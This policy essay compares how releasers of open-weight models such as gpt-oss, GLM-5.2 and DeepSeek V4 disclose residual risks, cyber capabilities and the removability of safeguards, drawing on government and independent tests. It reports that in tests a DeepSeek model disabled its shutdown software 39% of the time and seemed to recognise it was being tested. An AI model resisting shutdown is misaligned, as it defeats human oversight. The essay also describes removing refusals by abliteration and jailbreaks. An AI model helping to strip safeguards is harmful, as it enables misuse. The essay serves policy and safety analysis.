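The table compares what the companies disclosed about residual risks, evaluations and whether safeguards can be removed. For Inkling, it covers the model card, since that is the document an adopter is most likely to read.

| Subject | gpt-oss, on its card and in the paper | Inkling, on its card |
|---|---|---|
| Residual risk after removal of the safeguards | Described for biology and cybersecurity | A general conclusion that it adds nothing material |
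| Residual risk of the unmodified model | Refusal failures, invented facts, and weak resistance to users who try to override a developer's instructions | Compliance with some role-play and indirect requests, plus general limitations |
| Results for dangerous abilities | Reported test by test, with experts and other models for comparison | No scores |
| Test with the safeguards removed | Published, with its assumptions and limits | Mentioned, without method or results |
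| How completely refusals can be removed | Refusals fall to nearly 0% | Not stated |
| Cost, time and skill needed | An assumed budget and skill level for the whole attack | Not stated |

The two companies differ partly in how they define residual risk. On the card, Thinking Machines applies the term "residual risks" only to the unmodified model's "occasional tendency" to answer harmful requests that users disguise as role-play or phrase indirectly. It adds that any open-weight model would show the same tendency and advises adopters to install a filter such as Llama Guard. This advice is useful for someone building a chatbot, but it leaves out what a malicious user could do with a modified copy, which the company had tested. "Occasional" also seems an understatement for Inkling-Small, whose card has the same wording although its adversarial score is six points lower.

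OpenAI is more specific about where adopters need to be careful. On a test of whether a model follows a developer's instructions when a user tries to hijack the model, gpt-oss-120b scored 78%, compared with 92% for o4-mini. OpenAI warns that developers may therefore find it harder to prevent misuse through instructions alone.

Neither company gives a satisfactory answer on removability. Wallace and colleagues report that they could remove almost all refusals without damaging the model's general abilities, which is the most important fact and one most releasers omit. But the million-dollar budget covers the whole attack, including the specialised training, so an adopter can't work out from it what removing refusals alone would cost. That cost is probably a tiny fraction of the total. OpenAI noted in the card that it had left estimates of future costs for later work.

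Both cards also omit a warning that would help adopters, which is that ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals. On Inkling's card, Thinking Machines even advises against using the model in medicine or law without additional fine-tuning. The company tells adopters to run their own safety evaluation before deployment, but doesn't mention fine-tuning as a reason to do so.

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both ran the circumvention test in PAI's 2023 baseline for "Advanced" open models. OpenAI also almost completely met the baseline for publishing methods, results and gaps in biology and cybersecurity, though it withheld its thresholds and the details of the training. Thinking Machines' card meets the publishing baseline only partly, and only for tests of the unmodified model.

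Both companies used outside testers, as PAI asks, but METR's narrow review was not the independent audit that PAI's baseline also includes. Both chose the Apache 2.0 licence and so, like Meta with Muse Glimmer, fall short of PAI's practice on licences, although OpenAI added a usage policy. Neither can claim to have built in safety features that "cannot be easily removed", another of PAI's minimum practices. OpenAI's own paper proves this for gpt-oss. Thinking Machines' card gives no comparable figure, so a critic would have to modify Inkling to show that it missed the same practice.

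## GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek

Chinese companies published several of the strongest open-weight models of 2026, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 models. Much of the public evidence about these models' dangerous abilities comes from outsiders, especially government testing institutes in the United States and Britain. By contrast, OpenAI published its own tests of a maliciously fine-tuned version of gpt-oss when it released the model.

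### What Z.ai reported about GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, three days after giving its subscribers access. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) lists the model at 753 billion parameters and 1.51 terabytes, which makes it far too large for a home computer. Z.ai chose the MIT licence, which, like the Apache licence on gpt-oss and Inkling, doesn't prohibit harmful uses.

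Three weeks later, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published its own tests in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which compares them with the results Z.ai had reported. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks, with ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found that Z.ai had reported no benchmark results for cyber capabilities, safeguards, or resistance to attackers who try to hijack an agent.

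This finding covers only benchmark results. Z.ai may have described some risks in words, or run tests and kept them private. But in its 2023 baseline for open chat models, PAI asks developers to disclose test results and any gaps in the testing, and a developer that had not tested these areas could have said so in one sentence.

CAISI also cast doubt on Z.ai's claim about coding. It tested GLM-5.2 on a software-engineering benchmark that it had written and kept private so that no developer could train a model on the answers. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than the two models in Z.ai's comparison. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall ability to be similar to that of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

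DeepSeek seems to have tested more than it disclosed. In September 2025, SCMP's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported that the company had evaluated its models internally for severe risks, and that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not announce their findings. This fits one of the explanations Casper and colleagues offered for missing disclosures, that developers run tests without documenting them. However, the SCMP report relies on one anonymous source and predates the V4 models.

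Meta's card for Muse Glimmer includes biology and chemistry scores for Kimi K3, a competitor's model. Meta had an interest in showing that people could already download a more capable model than its own, and the scores don't measure how easily a user could remove Kimi K3's safeguards.

### How close the open models are in cybersecurity

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open and closed models. It covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI chose because each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open model when it came out.

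The first set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest would suit a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the hardest would normally need an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it.

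The institute also let the models attack simulated company networks by themselves. One attack, on a network of about 20 computers, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

From these results, AISI concluded that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for the open models it had tested in 2025. The new range slightly understates how far behind V4-Pro was. On the 32-step network, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models for cyber tasks, so V4-Pro trailed by more than seven months there.

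In 2024, NTIA wanted the US government to track this delay, which it called the "policymaking runway". Outsiders can measure it without the releaser's help, and defenders can use it to judge how long they have to prepare. But the delay may change. AISI warns that its results don't predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April 2026. The simulated networks also had no active defenders, so the tests may overstate what any of these models could do against a well-protected company.

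The open models were cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated runs would help with a step that the model completes occasionally, though not with one it can never complete. A statement of marginal risk that compares only success rates would omit this difference.

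Other testers reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2. CAISI found its cyber capabilities close to those of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack using each of 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the milestones, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

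Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also places the model near Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, but finds it less reliable. GLM-5.2 solved none of the scenarios in one set of long attacks, although it often completed the reconnaissance or an early stage. These testers used mostly different tasks, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the best closed models and still weak at long attacks.

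### Whether GLM-5.2 refuses harmful requests

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* relays a TechCrunch report that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on these tasks and refused none of them.

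GLM-5.2 does refuse some requests, which is easy to miss in the second finding. CAISI gave the model 30 cyber requests with an openly malicious or unauthorized purpose, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (ways of wording a request to get past refusals). But it never refused when they asked it to act as an agent and build working attacks in ten ExploitBench tasks, which state no malicious purpose.

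In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models the centre tested, but much more often than the American ones.

The two evaluations are compatible if SaferAI's tasks, like those in ExploitBench, didn't reveal a harmful purpose. GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend heavily on whether the user admits to wrongdoing, and an attacker would soon learn not to admit it. Complying when no harmful purpose is stated also helps honest users, such as Hugging Face when it investigated the attack on its own systems, so a low refusal rate on security tasks isn't only a fault.

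None of these refusal rates applies to a modified copy. CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place throughout and describes its results as a "lower bound" on how easily people could misuse the model. It did not test a copy altered by abliteration, a technique that finds the internal pattern associated with refusing and edits the model's weights to suppress it.

The effect of removing refusals depends on the subject. On the ten ExploitBench tasks, refusals didn't limit GLM-5.2's score, so removing them would probably not raise it much, although further training in hacking might. In biology, the model did refuse some questions, and a modified copy would presumably answer more of them. The centre's biology test measures whether the model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct, so it can't show how useful a copy without refusals would be to someone trying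 to make a weapon.

AISI had little trouble with refusals either. V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, usually one that involved reverse engineering, but the testers got it to comply by asking again a few times. The institute made no special effort to bring out the models' full abilities and thinks it slightly underestimated them. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible was a more demanding test than any that either government institute published for GLM-5.2 or V4-Pro.

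### What outside tests can replace

CAISI published its assessment 22 days after the weights of GLM-5.2 became public, so even an alarming result could not have stopped the release.

The table lists what readers of a model card need and whether outsiders can provide it once the weights are public. Several of the answers are inferences from how these tests worked.

| What readers need | Can outsiders provide it after release? |
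|---|---|
| Scores for dangerous abilities | Yes, as CAISI and AISI did for cybersecurity |
| A comparison with other open and closed models | Yes, if they also have access to the closed models |
| What the model can do without its refusals | Yes, by modifying a copy, though neither institute did so |
| The time, cost and skill needed to remove the refusals | Yes, for the methods they try |
| Which subjects the releaser removed from the training data | Only by guessing from gaps in the model's knowledge |
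| What the releaser tested before release, and what it found | No |
| Evidence in time to delay or cancel the release | No, unless the releaser gives them early access |

Outsiders can test how easily safeguards can be removed almost as well as the releaser can, because they have the same weights and can use the same public tools. For GLM-5.2, a government institute could have taken a few days to remove the refusals and reported how long it took. Adopters could have used that result even if it came after release.

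But outsiders choose which models to test, so less prominent releases may go without an independent assessment. The British institute sensibly used its limited staff to test two models that might lead in cybersecurity. It planned to test Kimi K3 only after Moonshot published the weights, which the company had said it would do at the end of July. A releaser could run similar tests on every model before publishing it.

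The version that outsiders test also matters. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so its results apply to the files that adopters get. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety company with core members from Tsinghua University, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 through DeepSeek's public service in October, so its results apply to the hosted model and can't show how an altered copy would behave.

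The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that Fangcun ran 34 evaluations, and that the model did better than earlier V4 versions in several of them. When the testers warned the model that it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. This fell to 2% when they explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. An adopter could include such an instruction in its own product. But the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

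DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, free computing or special access. That makes the assessment more independent, but it also limited Fangcun to examining what any customer could.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai disclosed more about its next model, GLM-5.3. On 14 August, it announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai also published the model's scores on two cyber benchmarks, CyberGym and ExploitBench, and arranged for vetted security partners to evaluate the model before it released the weights under the MIT licence.

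Z.ai had reported no cyber results for GLM-5.2 only two months earlier. The new scores let readers see why the company was worried. Readers can also compare them with the ExploitBench score CAISI had already published for GLM-5.2, though only roughly, because CAISI ran its own version of the test.

The two-week delay is a short version of the staged release that PAI recommended for frontier models. It gives the partners time to use the model to find and repair some flaws. It does less to make the controls reliable, because users can undo any refusals that Z.ai strengthened during the delay. A report of what the partners found would have remained useful for longer, especially if they had tried removing those refusals.

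*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts the delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open models with such abilities. His concern is reasonable, although OpenAI competes with Z.ai. Registration can continue for as long as a model is dangerous, whereas Z.ai's restrictions ended when it published the weights.

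### Chinese guidance on open models

In September 2025, a standards body associated with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, also warned about open releases when it updated its AI Safety Governance Framework. According to tech360.tv, the body said that publishing foundation models "will widen their impact and complicate repairs" and make it easier for criminals to train malicious versions. It also warned that flaws in an open model can pass to the products built on it. PAI and NTIA raised much the same concerns about releases that nobody can reverse.

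DeepSeek gave adopters similar advice that month in a *Nature* paper on R1, recommending that developers who use open models in their services adopt "comparable risk control measures". This at least makes clear that some of the work falls to adopters, but it is less specific than the list of protections that Kapoor and colleagues had asked for.

Another Chinese voluntary framework concentrates on what AI systems might do by themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a February technical report that applies the framework, describes experiments on deception, self-replication and agents that change for the worse as they expand their own memory and tools. It also proposes and tests ways to reduce these risks. Such experiments could improve a releaser's evaluations, but they don't measure how easily a person could retrain the model to cause harm.

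Chinese developers had made their own safety promises by the start of 2025. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) presented these as increasingly similar to Western ones. Documents showing how companies would keep these promises were slower to appear. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight developers against the European code of practice. Its table names a safety framework for each of the five American and British developers, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

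### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a *Summary of the DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy* in the transparency section of its website. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. The European AI Act also uses the term "systemic risk", and the four subjects closely match those in the European code of practice, which DeepSeek has not signed. European law may therefore have influenced the policy, which is voluntary outside Europe.

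DeepSeek will assess a model separately for release as open weights and for use through its website and API. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) lists three kinds of evaluation, which cover what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well risk mitigations work. The difference between the first two matters most for risks such as deception, since a model may be able to deceive people without tending to do so.

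The model then gets a level for each of the four subjects, based on how it compares with other companies' models. The table combines the conditions reported in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* and IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

| Level | Ability in that subject | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
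| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analyse the model against DeepSeek's risk limits ("red lines"), reduce the risks, consider a staged release, and get approval from an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Also show, and record internally, that the residual risk is safely below the red lines |

The ethics committee must have at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as security, law and product development. It can invite outside experts. If the committee finds the residual risk unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

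Setting a level for each subject is a good idea, because a model can be average at most things and still be unusually good at biology. The policy also gives DeepSeek a stated reason to withhold weights, which might otherwise be hard for a company committed to open release.

The main weakness is that the levels depend on what other companies have released, so one careless release could lower the standard for the next. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the strongest open model scores 45 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 70. A DeepSeek model that scores 50 would be at L2 and need the committee's approval. If a competitor had published an open model scoring 55 the week before, the same model would be at L1, and DeepSeek could publish it after an ordinary safety assessment.

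The red lines could prevent this if they are absolute limits, but the full analysis against them is required only at L2 and above. L3 may also rarely apply. According to AISI's results, V4-Pro trailed the closed frontier by at least five months in cybersecurity, so it would have been well short of L3 there.

### Removed safeguards in DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek requires every model it plans to release openly to be tested in all four subjects without "service-layer" guardrails, which run on its own servers. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that these guardrails don't come with the weights. Meta's chatbot results for Muse Glimmer would not meet this requirement because they came from systems with filters.

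Such a test still falls short of a safeguard-removal test, because the model keeps the refusals it learned in training. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the requirement is meant to match how downstream users could run the model. The same reasoning supports testing a retrained copy, but neither TechNode nor 刘 mentions this. DeepSeek could include a test of a retrained copy when it evaluates its risk-reduction measures, and it should make that explicit in a future version of the policy.

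The public may also learn little from the tests. DeepSeek has to record an L3 model's safety margin in writing, but Yicai Global describes the records as internal and mentions no promise to publish evaluation results or a model's level. If DeepSeek releases an L3 model, the public will have to trust that its committee was right. OpenAI also asked for trust when it withheld its thresholds for gpt-oss, but it did publish the test results.

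DeepSeek could improve on this with little effort by printing each model's four levels on its model card, along with the names of the comparison models. This would reveal nothing useful to an attacker, and outsiders could check the levels against their own tests.

### Why DeepSeek still publishes weights

DeepSeek remains committed to open weights and designed the policy to preserve their benefits. According to Yicai Global, its reasons are that open models promote academic research and economic innovation, improve transparency, and strengthen society's defences. In an earlier explanation of how its models work, DeepSeek also said it aimed for "technological inclusivity", so that more people can share in the technology.

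The tests of GLM-5.2 give some support to the argument about transparency, because CAISI could examine the model on its own servers without asking Z.ai for access. Li Xiaojian, Fangcun's chief executive, makes a similar point in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, contrasting open models with closed ones whose internal workings few independent researchers can study.

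However, the weights don't show which tests the developer ran before release, or which results made it hesitate. 刘 notes that it is not yet clear whether companies will enforce their own safety commitments when these conflict with commercial interests. For DeepSeek, the first evidence could come from the next model that reaches L2, if the company discloses that the model reached that level.
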